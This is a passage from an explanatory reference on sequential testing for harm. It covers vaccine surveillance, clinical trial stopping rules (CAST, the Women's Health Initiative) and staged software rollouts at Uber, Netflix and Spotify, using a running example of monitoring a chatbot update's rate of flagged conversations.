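| Month | Expected cases so far | Observed cases so far | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
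| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.82 |

By month 3, the data are about 46 times as probable under the best-fitting risk as under the background rate. Ville's threshold of 20 gives no guarantee for this ratio, because the researchers choose the best-fitting risk after seeing the data. The critical value must be calculated in a way that accounts for the planned length of surveillance and the timing of the looks. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a version that uses alpha spending.

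*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that Brown and colleagues tested MaxSPRT on five drugs whose harms were already known, using six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT produced a signal for four of the five, including the painkiller rofecoxib and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, and for neither of the two allergy drugs that served as negative controls. The result is encouraging, but seven drugs are too few to estimate an error rate.

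Rarer harms take longer to find. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* simulated 10,000 vaccination campaigns with two added risks. The signal for fever-related seizures came most often after two months, and surveillance almost always found it. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a much rarer nerve disorder, the signal came most often after six months, and surveillance missed it in 10% of the campaigns.

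An inaccurate background rate can make even a well-designed sequential test give the wrong result. In an early trial run, the Datalink's researchers tried to detect the known seizure risk of an older whooping cough vaccine. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the older vaccine appeared safer than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. If the chatbot team improved its filter and then compared the new version with last month's conversations, it would face the same problem.

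A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the vaccine caused the harm. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following rapid analysis with a large cohort study, because early samples allow only limited adjustment for other differences between people. Authorities may also act before any sequential test gives a signal, as US regulators did when they paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in 2021.

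### Harms that appear late

Some harms are common enough to detect but take time to show. A program with a memory leak keeps using more memory without releasing it, and crashes when none is left. That may happen within minutes on one device and after hours on another, so a short canary test can end before most of the crashes occur.

Lindon and Kallus (2026) developed a test for this situation in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*. Devices join the experiment at different times, when somebody starts the app. At each moment, the test estimates how many of the devices that have joined so far would have run out of memory by now if all of them had the new version, and how many if all had the old one. With an even split between versions, each estimate is twice the number of affected devices in that version's group.

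Earlier sequential tests for delayed events assume proportional hazards, meaning that the new version multiplies the risk of a crash by the same factor at every moment. A memory leak violates this assumption because the risk grows as memory runs out. Lindon and Kallus avoid the assumption by treating each device's possible crash times as fixed and relying only on the random assignment.

They also show that the error in the estimated difference generally can't behave like a fair game, because the same device might crash at one time under the new version and at another under the old. They therefore construct a separate 97.5% confidence sequence for each version and combine the two into a 95% sequence for the difference. The combined sequence contained the true difference at every moment in 99% of 200 simulated assignments. In a real canary test with an even split, the method detected an increase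 in memory errors almost immediately.

Early detection is not guaranteed, though, and early results can even favor the worse version. In the simulation, the new version produced a reward, such as a purchase, sooner than the old one, but fewer users ever produced one and the rewards were smaller. The new version therefore looked better at first but ended up behind. A release that only delays crashes could look safer in the same way. The confidence sequence remains correct about what has happened so far but does not predict what will happen next. Lindon and Kallus suggest that experimenters will often need to keep monitoring until they have observed every user for a period fixed in advance.

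Late reports can also change data that the team has already tested. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential surveillance methods usually assume that data from earlier tests stay the same. That assumption fails if complaints about day 2 arrive on day 3. The team can avoid this by including a day's conversations only after their reporting period has ended.

For the chatbot, a delay of one day would cancel much of the benefit of the early looks. Suppose the harm becomes visible through complaints that always come the day after a conversation, at the same rates as the flagged conversations. The look on day 3 then covers only the 60,000 conversations per group from days 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.96, its chance of detecting the larger harm is 49% instead of 98%. If the team moves to 50% of traffic, it will very probably detect the harm on day 4, but by then it should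 expect 380 extra harmful conversations. If it holds the rollout at 20% for that day, it will have the same evidence and should expect 230.

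## Stopping for harm in clinical trials

The chatbot team sees its own results as they arrive and decides what to do. Large clinical trials usually divide this work. A data monitoring committee, often called a data and safety monitoring board in the United States, reviews the interim results and advises whether the trial should continue. The sponsor, which is the company or public body responsible for the trial, decides.

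### Who sees the results and who decides

In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug and who a placebo. At intervals, statisticians compare the groups and send the figures to the data monitoring committee, whose members should have no stake in the outcome. The committee is often the only group that sees unblinded results while the trial is running, according to *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

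Keeping the interim results secret protects the trial. If doctors heard that the drug was slightly ahead, some would stop enrolling patients rather than risk their getting the placebo, and nobody would find out whether the early lead was luck. A company that saw the results could also change the trial in ways that favoured its product.

The committee advises rather than decides because it doesn't run the trial. The sponsor has to inform regulators and doctors, arrange for patients to come off the drug safely, and answer for the result. It may also know about findings from other trials. The committee and sponsor are not always fully separate, though. In both trials described below, the sponsor was the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and some of its staff saw unblinded results before the committee made its recommendation.

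The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), supports this division of roles. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), the FDA regards the committee's main responsibility as recommending to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. The FDA had not finalised the draft by July 2026, so its final guidance was still *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

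The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005) took effect in January 2006. The agency supplemented it with *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), partly to clarify who is responsible for carrying out a committee's decisions. Teerenstra (2025), a statistician at the Dutch medicines regulator, mentions a plan to revise the 2005 guideline. Under ICH's general guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), the committee likewise makes recommendations to the sponsor. *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline* reports that the agency has combined that guideline's main text with the new Annex 2 in one document.

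### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

Many trials set a lower stopping boundary for harm than for benefit. Proof that a drug works has to persuade regulators and doctors who may doubt it, and a mistaken finding would expose many future patients to a useless drug. Stopping for harm only requires enough evidence that it would be unjustifiable to keep giving the drug to the people in the trial.

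The argument is weaker when doctors already prescribe the drug widely. If a trial stops on weak evidence of harm, doctors may not believe the result, and patients outside the trial will keep taking the drug. A committee may therefore have to wait for stronger evidence than it would need to protect only the trial's own patients.

In the chatbot example, suppose the company also tests whether the update reduces flagged conversations, and allows a total error rate of 2.5% for that finding. A symmetric design would also allow 2.5% for harm, which requires a z of about 2.46 at each of the four looks. To show the drawbacks of a lower boundary, the table compares this one with the 5% boundary from the earlier sections and with an uncorrected threshold.

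| Threshold for harm, every day | Harmless updates stopped, per 1,000 | Larger harm stopped by day 2 | Average extra flagged conversations (larger harm) | Milder harm missed by day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.46 (symmetric) | 25 | 32% | 111 | 36% |
| 2.19 (looser) | 50 | 43% | 93 | 25% |
| 1.645 (uncorrected) | 160 | 65% | 62 | 10% |

The looser boundary doubles the number of false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many updates are harmful. Suppose one in ten updates has the larger harm and the rest are harmless. Over 1,000 updates, the looser boundary would then cause about 23 more false alarms than the symmetric one and prevent about 1,800 more flagged conversations, or about 80 for each additional false alarm. Moving from the looser boundary to the uncorrected threshold would prevent only about 31 more for each additional false alarm.

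A false alarm in a trial may permanently end research on a useful treatment, whereas a company can release a wrongly stopped update the following week. The case for loosening the boundary only a little is therefore stronger in trials.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and those with more of them are more likely to die. During the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the extra beats, because they believed the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with placebos.

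According to *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, the investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients, follow them for three years, and test only for benefit, at a one-sided level of 5%. Patients first took one or more of the drugs without blinding. Only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% could enter the comparison, so the trial selected people whom the drugs appeared to help.

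The committee met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, and made the plan stricter. It lowered the significance level for benefit to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm at the same level. Both boundaries were set by alpha spending. The information fraction was based on the expected number of sudden deaths, initially 425 and later 300. The committee called the harm boundary advisory because it did not want to wait for the results to cross it if other evidence was already worrying.

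The committee first saw results in September 1988, when 1,147 patients had entered the comparison. There had been 19 sudden deaths among 571 patients in one group and 3 among 576 in the other. The committee had chosen to have the groups labelled only Drug X and Drug Y, so it did not know that the 19 deaths were in the group taking the active drugs. Only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, and the trial was meant to study long-term use, so the committee made no recommendation and stayed blinded.

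For two groups of about equal size, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. With 19 deaths against 3, z is 3.4, and DeMets and Friedman report that this result would have crossed the advisory boundary. An O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would have required a z of nearly 10 at this point. Even if all 22 deaths had occurred on the drugs, z would have been only 4.7, so no split of the deaths could have stopped the trial under that boundary.

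But the count was incomplete. If the trial's staff had searched the clinics for unreported deaths that month, they would have found 22 deaths against 10. The z would then have been about 2.1, which would not have crossed the boundary. The committee would have been in an awkward position if it had stopped the trial on the first figures and then seen the evidence weaken.

The coordinating centre kept checking the data every month, and in late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the difference had grown. The committee held a conference call on 2 March and asked which group was which. It then requested checks, before its next meeting, that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and that the clinics had reported all their deaths.

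The results persisted, and by the meeting on 16 and 17 April, the comparison of all three drugs with placebo had crossed the harm boundary. Most of the events involved encainide and flecainide. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures for these two drugs after an average of 10 months of follow-up.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
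| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The committee recommended stopping both drugs, with only about 15% of the expected events recorded. The boundary applied to the three drugs together, so it did not settle what to do about moricizine. Few patients had taken moricizine, and its results were slightly favourable, so the committee let that part of the trial continue. DeMets and Friedman explain that stopping on evidence that failed to persuade doctors would have left patients outside the trial at risk, while waiting for more evidence would have harmed patients inside it.

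The investigators redesigned the moricizine trial to include a placebo group in the first two weeks, when previously every patient had taken a drug. This made it possible to tell whether the drug was causing early deaths. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks. The difference did not cross the harm boundary, and the committee decided to look again in three months. In July the count was 15 against 3, a significant difference (p = 0.02 after correction for the repeated looks). The chance that the longer part of the trial would show a benefit had also fallen below 10%, and the committee recommended stopping.

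### The Women's Health Initiative

By the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormones taken after menopause protected against heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative tested this in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus, giving 8,506 of them oestrogen plus progestin and 8,102 a placebo. Its investigators expected to finish in 2005, after an average of 8.5 years of follow-up. The trial's main results appeared in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002).

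Since the hormones could prevent some diseases and cause others, the committee and the trial's statisticians spent a long time on the monitoring plan. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the statisticians invented possible interim results and each committee member said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. Their answers showed that they relied mainly on heart disease, which the hormones were expected to reduce, and breast cancer, which they were expected to increase.

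The plan used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for interim looks every six months, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5% for benefit and 5% for harm. The looser harm boundary was meant to protect volunteers who were healthy when they joined. The harm boundary for breast cancer used the full 5%, while the other diseases split an error rate under a Bonferroni correction, which made their boundaries much stricter.

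Once an outcome had crossed its boundary for harm, the committee would consider stopping only if a global index also indicated harm, with a z of at least 1. The index counted each woman once, at her first heart disease event, breast cancer, stroke, blood clot in the lung, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, hip fracture or death from another cause. This kept a rise in one disease from ending the trial if the hormones were preventing as many cases of others. The index's weakness was that it counted a hip fracture and a fatal stroke equally. The planners had considered weighting the diseases by severity but found it hard to agree on weights.

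By late 1999, after five interim looks, the hormone group had slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. No disease had crossed its stopping boundary, but the committee had the investigators warn participants in 2000 and again in 2001. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), the committee's own account, reports that the committee deliberated over these unexpected effects for several years.

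The test was also slow to detect early harm, because it gave little weight to events soon after a woman joined. The weight rose from zero to its full value over three years for heart disease and over ten years for cancer. The planners had assumed that hormones take years to act and that early differences would mostly be due to chance. When another trial reported early heart disease in women taking the same hormones, the committee asked to see unweighted results as well.

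The tenth look used data up to 28 February 2002. In the table, a positive z means harm, as in the chatbot examples, although the trial's papers use the opposite sign. The hormone group had 5% more women than the placebo group, so its counts would be slightly higher even if the hormones had no effect.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Weighted z | Unweighted z | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
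| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | 3.19 | 2.05 | 2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | 1.23 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 3.25 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 66 | 31 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 3.25 |
| Endometrial cancer | 22 | 24 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | −2.73 | −2.51 | 3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | −1.89 | −2.20 | 3.25 |
| Death from other causes | 152 | 153 | −0.81 | −0.76 | 3.25 |
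| Global index | 713 | 592 | 1.62 | 2.38 | 1.00 |

In early April, the statisticians found that the z-statistic for breast cancer had crossed its boundary and that the global index supported a finding of overall harm. They repeated the analysis with two more months of data before the committee's next meeting, on 31 May. The z-statistic fell to 2.92, still above the boundary. The committee unanimously recommended stopping the trial, and the sponsor's director, who was at the meeting, accepted.

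The committee concluded that the increase in breast cancer, together with some increase in heart disease, strokes and blood clots, outweighed fewer fractures and possibly fewer colorectal cancers. The final report, with data to the end of April, recorded 166 breast cancers in the treatment group and 124 in the placebo group. It also recorded a global index event in 751 women on treatment and 623 on placebo, which is 19 more women with an event for every 10,000 treated for a year. That risk is small for one person but hard to justify in a drug meant to prevent disease in healthy people.

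The looser boundary made no difference at this look, because breast cancer's z of 3.19 would also have crossed the boundary of 2.68 for a heart disease benefit. The plan's separate boundary for breast cancer and its use of a weighted test mattered more. Breast cancer would have fallen just short of the stricter boundary of 3.25 used for the other diseases. With the unweighted test, no disease would have crossed its boundary, although blood clots would have come very close.

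The choice of test also affected how people received the result. The report gave unweighted estimates for simplicity. The 95% interval for breast cancer ran from no increase to a 59% increase, so some critics doubted that the finding was real. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that showing the planned analysis alongside the other estimates might have prevented these doubts.

### When committees depart from the boundary

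A parallel trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, and it ended without crossing any boundary. By November 2003, 144 women on oestrogen and 106 on placebo had had a stroke, giving a z of 2.54, below the boundary of 2.79. But the oestrogen group had fewer breast cancers and hip fractures, and 623 women in each group had had a global index event. The committee could not agree on a recommendation. The sponsor set up a separate committee to review the results, then stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of benefit for the heart.

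Committees can also continue a trial after its results cross a stopping boundary. *The data monitoring experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes a programme of three trials of candesartan, a drug for heart failure. At one interim look, the reduction in deaths from all causes met the guideline for stopping for benefit, but the committee recommended continuing. Only one of the three trials had reached even ordinary statistical significance, and the committee wanted proof strong enough to change medical practice.

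Candesartan's final reduction in the death rate was 9%, with a p-value of 0.055, so stopping early would have made the drug look better at preventing death than it did at the end. But candesartan also reduced the combined rate of cardiovascular death and hospital admission for heart failure by 16%, and continuing the trial left patients on placebo without that protection for longer. The trial had crossed a boundary for benefit, and a committee would need stronger reasons to continue past a boundary for harm, because patients would keep taking a drug that appeared to be hurting them.

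These cases support the view that boundaries guide a committee's judgement and do not replace it. DeMets and Friedman think this is especially true for harm, where a committee may reasonably act before any boundary is crossed. Anderson and colleagues also value a detailed plan, because it gives members a common starting point and makes it harder to pick whichever outcome looks worst after seeing the data.

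The committee's judgement changes the error rates. A 5% false alarm rate applies if the committee follows the boundary. If it also stops some trials that have not crossed the boundary, there will be more false alarms. If it continues some trials after a crossing for harm, there will be fewer false alarms, but it will miss more real harm.

### When one event suspends dosing

Early-phase and vaccine trials often also suspend dosing while experts investigate a single unexplained serious illness. One case is too little data for a statistical test, so the investigators examine the patient's medical history, the timing of the illness and whether the treatment could plausibly have caused it.

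In the first trials of a drug in humans, the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next matters as well. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited after the first dose, they could have spared most of the others. European regulators later asked sponsors to plan such a wait.

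The best-known recent pause came on 6 September 2020, when AstraZeneca halted vaccination worldwide in the much larger trials of the COVID-19 vaccine it was developing with Oxford University. A participant in Britain had developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. Independent experts reviewed the case and advised that the British trial could resume, which it did on 12 September with the regulator's agreement. The American trial remained on hold until 23 October, when the FDA allowed it to restart.

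Here the sponsor stopped giving the vaccine before the experts gave their advice, whereas in CAST and the Women's Health Initiative patients kept taking the drugs while the committee weighed the evidence. The pause did not mean that the vaccine had caused the illness. The trials had already paused once in July because another participant had neurological symptoms, which doctors later attributed to previously undiagnosed multiple sclerosis.

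A single-event rule has no fixed false alarm rate, because the more people a trial treats, the more likely one of them will fall seriously ill by coincidence. If the chatbot's one-in-a-million harm were equally common under both versions, a rule that suspends the rollout at the first case would interrupt about half of all harmless updates by day 4. After full release, the harm would trigger the rule on about 63% of days.

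The rule is therefore most useful at the early stages, when coincidences are rare and little else can detect the harm. It also depends on quick review, so that a false alarm delays the trial by days instead of ending it. The delay can be much longer, as in the American pause, which lasted nearly seven weeks before the trial resumed.

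## Gradual software releases and online experiments

The Women's Health Initiative's committee reviewed the trial's results every six months. In an online experiment, product managers and engineers can watch the results on a dashboard that updates all day, and often any of them can end the test. Checking takes no effort, so they do it whenever they are curious.

### Peeking and the always-valid p-value

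Experimenters peek when they keep checking a test designed for a single analysis and stop once they see a result they like. Lindon and colleagues call the practice "rife within the industry". Spotify's *What is a Peeking Problem?* attributes it to pressure at work, where product managers want to know whether a change works and engineers want to free capacity for the next experiment. More than 300 teams at Spotify run over 10,000 experiments a year. If most of the changes are harmless, each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate adds nearly 100 false alarms a year.

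Engineers also have a good reason to check repeatedly. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021), a review of the field, points out that "continuous monitoring" has a second meaning in software operations, where it means watching a running system and sending alerts when it fails. Outages need frequent checks so that engineers can respond to them quickly.

Ramesh Johari, Leo Pekelis and David Walsh brought a solution to the problem of repeated looks into commercial use. Pekelis and Walsh worked for Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, and Johari advised it. Their paper *Always Valid Inference* shows a typical dashboard for a test in which both groups had the same version. The displayed "chance to beat baseline" still rose above 95% at one point, and anyone watching then could have declared a winner.

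Johari and his colleagues argued that users were right to watch their results, because they want to find real effects quickly. They kept the dashboard but based it on an always-valid p-value, calculated from the mixture test described earlier. Someone with stricter standards can apply a 1% threshold to the same p-value without knowing when or why the experimenter stopped. The commercial version launched in January 2015 on a platform with thousands of clients. *Peeking at A/B Tests*, a 2017 conference paper, presented the problem and the solution to other companies.

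The team also compared how much data the sequential test and an ordinary test would need, using more than 40,000 of the platform's past experiments. For each one, it calculated the data an ordinary test would have needed if the experimenter had known the effect in advance. The sequential test was sometimes shorter, but it could also take two to three times as much data. When the experimenter's guess of the effect was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was usually much shorter. If the guess is too low, this is because the ordinary test collects more data than necessary. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the expected effect, so expecting half the true effect makes the ordinary test four times as long as it needs to be. If the guess is too high, the ordinary test is short but likely to miss the effect.

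### How Uber monitors and widens a release

Zhao and colleagues adapted the mixture test for Uber's staged rollouts. Engineers put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off for chosen users. One algorithm tests the results every hour and can signal a stop, and another sets how many more users get the new code.

The monitoring has to allow for people who use the app many times. Uber's correction, the delete-a-group jackknife, works as follows:

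1. A hash function turns each user's ID into a number from 1 to 10, so all of one person's sessions fall into the same partition.
2. The software calculates the average of the measure ten times, leaving out a different partition each time.
3. It estimates the variance from the spread of these averages.

With R partitions, the formula is

variance = (R − 1)/R × Σ (average without partition r − overall average)²

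If a few heavy users have unusual results, they raise or lower the result for their whole partition, which increases the estimated variance. The jackknife needs only a total for each partition, while the two other corrections Uber tried need the record of every event. With ten partitions, the variance estimate is typically wrong by almost half, and Zhao and colleagues note that more partitions would improve it.

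Uber sets the mixing variance to 1.96² times the squared standard error, according to an appendix, and this choice may weaken the anytime-valid guarantee. If the software recalculates the mixing variance at every look, as the appendix seems to imply, the threshold for z stays at about 3.1. A fixed threshold cannot control the false positive rate of a test that runs forever, although 3.1 is high enough for a rollout that lasts a week.

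The simplest schedule for widening a release is time-based. Engineers fix the stages in advance, and the software moves to the next stage on schedule if the test has raised no alarm. This schedule is easy to understand, but the release may grow too fast while the results are uncertain or too slowly once they are clear.

A power-based schedule aims for enough data to detect a specified harm. Zhao and colleagues fitted this formula to simulations:

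sample per group ≈ (0.35 − 0.79 ln β) × (v₁ + v₂)/δ² × [ln(−2 ln α) − 2 ln α]

where δ is the harm, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of single observations in the two groups, and α and β are the permitted rates of false alarms and missed harm. For the chatbot's larger harm, with α = 5% and β = 10%, it gives about 270,000 conversations per group, slightly more than the ramp collects by day 3. If the observed harm is larger than δ, the software uses the observed harm instead. Suppose that on day 1 the filter flagged 30 conversations in the new group and 20 in the control group. The target would fall to about 67,000, so the software would expose fewer people while still collecting enough data to confirm a harm of that size.

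A risk-based schedule limits the total damage. The team chooses a number of harmful events, C, and the probability R with which it would accept exceeding that number. The software then widens the release as far as this limit allows. With R = 10%, the new version may handle a total of about

C/(m + 1.28 × s)

conversations, where m is the estimated harm per conversation and s its uncertainty. Uber's version also includes a prior, which the next table leaves out. The table assumes that the chatbot team accepts 100 extra flagged conversations and has finished day 2.

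| Observed increase so far, per 1,000 | z | Share of traffic allowed on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6% |

Under the fixed timetable, the share would be 20% in all three cases.

Zhao and colleagues compared the schedules on a week of real data with hourly tests. They split the users at random 200 times without changing anything, and 200 times with an artificial difference that averaged 5%. Each schedule also had to reach 90% power against a 5% difference before full release. A change that harmful would go undetected only about one time in ten, so the absence of an alarm is evidence against harm of that size.

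| Schedule | False alarms | Harm detected | Hours to detection | Hours to full release without harm | Harmful runs that exceeded the damage limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based: 1, 5, 20, 50% | 1% | 97% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based: 1, 10, 20, 50% | 1% | 99% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 1.5% | 99% | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 1% | 99% | 44 | 52 | 12% |

Hourly looks over a week therefore caused few false alarms. With only 200 runs, the small differences in detection could be due to chance. But moving from 5% to 10% of users on day 2 nearly doubled the share of harmful runs that exceeded the limit, and led to detection only six hours sooner. The risk-based schedule was faster than both time-based schedules and exceeded the limit no more often than the slower one.

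These results apply to a common event. The measure averaged 70%, so a 5% relative difference is 3.5 percentage points, and around 10,000 observations were usually enough. The chatbot's larger harm is only 0.05 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues warn that the schedules could rank differently in other settings, and they recommend starting with the time-based one.

### Netflix's canary tests

Uber's test compares averages. In their work on canary tests at Netflix, Lindon and colleagues considered comparing only averages too narrow. One of Netflix's main measures is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged but lengthen it for viewers with slow connections, who already wait the longest.

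Netflix therefore compares whole distributions. The test checks whether, for every possible delay, the new version starts at least as large a share of videos within that time as the old version does. If so, everyone who prefers shorter delays should accept the new version, however much weight they give to very long delays.

The software draws a band around each version's cumulative curve, which shows the share of videos that have started by each delay. The distance from the observed curve to the edge of its band is

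0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)]/n}

where n is the number of observations and each version gets half of the permitted error rate as its α. The test detects a harm as soon as the new version's band lies entirely below the old one's at any delay.

A test of a harmless update could run forever, so Lindon and colleagues added a second stopping rule. The test also ends when the bands show that the new version is worse by less than a chosen tolerance at every delay. Because the bands narrow at a known rate, developers can calculate the maximum sample size in advance. With a 5% error rate, a tolerance of 5 percentage points requires at most about 52,000 observations per group, and a tolerance of 1 point requires at most about 1.3 million.

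This method is much less suitable for rare harms. Detecting an increase of 0.5 flagged conversations per 1,000 with the bands would require nearly 140 million conversations per group.

For errors and other events, Netflix uses counts. A server logs each error or each successful start of a video, and the test compares the time between events in the two groups. This assumes that the pattern of these times stays stable during the test, which is reasonable for a minute of heavy traffic but doubtful for a rarely used device that needs hours of data.

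*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* avoids the assumption by ignoring the gaps between events and recording only which group each event came from, much as the bet on pairs does. This works even if traffic is ten times higher in the evening, because it rises in both groups.

The published detection times are very short:

- The test found an increase in the start delay after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the 99% interval for the increase in the median was 11 to 255 milliseconds.
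- It found a drop in successful starts after 11 seconds.
- In another canary, the count method detected a bug that affected about 60% of devices in less than a second.

Netflix's earlier method, a single test at the end, would have taken 30 minutes or more in the first two cases. In the third case, if no video started on the affected devices, the new version's share of all starts would fall from 50% to 29%. A well-chosen bet would then need only about 32 starts to reach a wealth of 20, which makes that result less surprising.

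All three cases come from a service with very high traffic, and the people who found them chose them as illustrations, so the cases do not show how long detection typically takes. Detecting the chatbot's larger harm would require more than 100,000 conversations per group, however fast the software was.

Netflix's engineers had been repeatedly running tests designed to be used only once, so that they could catch problems sooner. Lindon and colleagues simulated this 100 times with identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs, while the sequential test gave none.

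Netflix has also reduced the data its tests need. Lindon and colleagues used regression adjustment to predict each device's performance after an update from its performance before, then tested only the variation left unexplained. On average, the adjusted test needed half as many observations to finish.

### Spotify's daily looks

Spotify uses group sequential tests with alpha spending. Its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains that the choice of test depends on whether results arrive in batches or continuously, and on whether the experimenter can estimate the maximum sample size. Most of Spotify's data arrive once a day, and Spotify can estimate fairly well from past traffic how many users an experiment will reach.

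Spotify supported the choice by simulating 100,000 experiments for each setting, each with 500 people per group and a one-sided error rate of 5%. The power figures are for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Test | False positives, 14 looks | Power, 14 looks | Power, a look after every observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, correct planned sample | 5% | 90% | not calculated |
| Group sequential, planned sample 50% too large | 3% | 83% | not calculated |
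| Mixture test, tuned to the true effect | 1% | 72% | 77% |
| Bonferroni correction | 2% | 75% | 40% |

With 14 looks, even the crude Bonferroni correction did better than the mixture test. According to a Spotify lesson for experimenters, a group sequential test with 20 looks needs 9% more data than a single analysis to reach 80% power, and an always-valid test needs 139% more. These figures refer to the planned sample, and many experiments stop before reaching it.

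Spotify's platform now plans one look for each day of the experiment and allows a cumulative false-positive probability of α × t² by the time a fraction t of the planned information has been collected. For the chatbot, this rule gives thresholds of about 4.3, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.7 on the four days. Under it, the larger harm would cause an average of about 140 extra flagged conversations, almost the same as under the mixture test with daily looks (137). But Spotify's rule would detect the milder harm 86% of the time, compared with 45% for the mixture test.

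The argument for anytime-valid tests is that they control the false positive rate even when a team misjudges how much data it will collect. When the experiments in Spotify's simulation collected more data than planned, the group sequential test's false positive rate rose to 7–8%, even with a standard correction. A test for harm could have the same problem if a team kept an update at 50% of traffic for longer than it intended.

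Adobe made the opposite choice from Spotify. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that lets its users check results continuously and stop whenever they like. This suits a company that sells testing software, because it cannot know how much traffic each customer will have or how carefully they will plan. Spotify switches to always-valid tests, with a boundary from Maharaj and colleagues, when an experimenter wants continuous results and gives no expected sample size.

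Spotify also recommends anytime-valid tests for catching large harms in continuous data, since any reasonable test has enough power to detect them. Group sequential boundaries become impractical to calculate beyond a few hundred looks. But checking hourly for a week takes only 168 looks, so a rollout like Uber's, with a fixed timetable and predictable traffic, could use either method.

### When the comparison itself is faulty

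A sequential boundary protects only against chance, not against changes in the mix of users and conditions as a rollout grows. Uber keeps its two groups equal to avoid the Simpson's paradox that these changes can cause. Suppose the chatbot team instead used everyone on the old version as its control group. The update is harmless, but both versions have 2 flagged conversations per 1,000 on each of the first three days and 3 per 1,000 on day 4. The pooled rates would be 2.66 per 1,000 for the new version and 2.15 for the old one, because the new version has a larger share of its conversations on day 4. This difference is as large as the harm in the main example, with a z of about 8, and the team would stop the update under every boundary in this reference.

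Equal groups don't solve every problem of this kind. Zhao and colleagues warn that a company may test a feature in a few cities and then release it everywhere, including to kinds of users that the test hardly covered. Rates can also change during a test without any ramp. In an experiment with two sign-up pages, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* first assumed that each page had a constant success rate, and the confidence sequence shrank until no rate fitted all the data. When the analysis assumed only that the ratio between the two pages' rates was constant, it found the better page in about a week instead of the planned nine weeks.

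Repeated measurements of the same people can make even a correct sequential test unreliable. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) calls this the "Peeking Problem 2.0". The problem became more pressing as faster data systems began to deliver several measurements per user during an experiment. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* refers back to a small simulation in which standard sequential tests gave too many false alarms with open-ended measures, which keep changing for as long as a user stays in the experiment.

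Total minutes of music since joining is such a measure. Suppose every user has joined by day 5, and the test measures information by the number of users. On day 6 the test would count no new information and treat the look as adding almost no risk of a false positive, even though everyone's total has changed, and z with it. According to Spotify, a statistical model of each user's repeated measurements, with suitable standard errors, restores control of the false positive rate.

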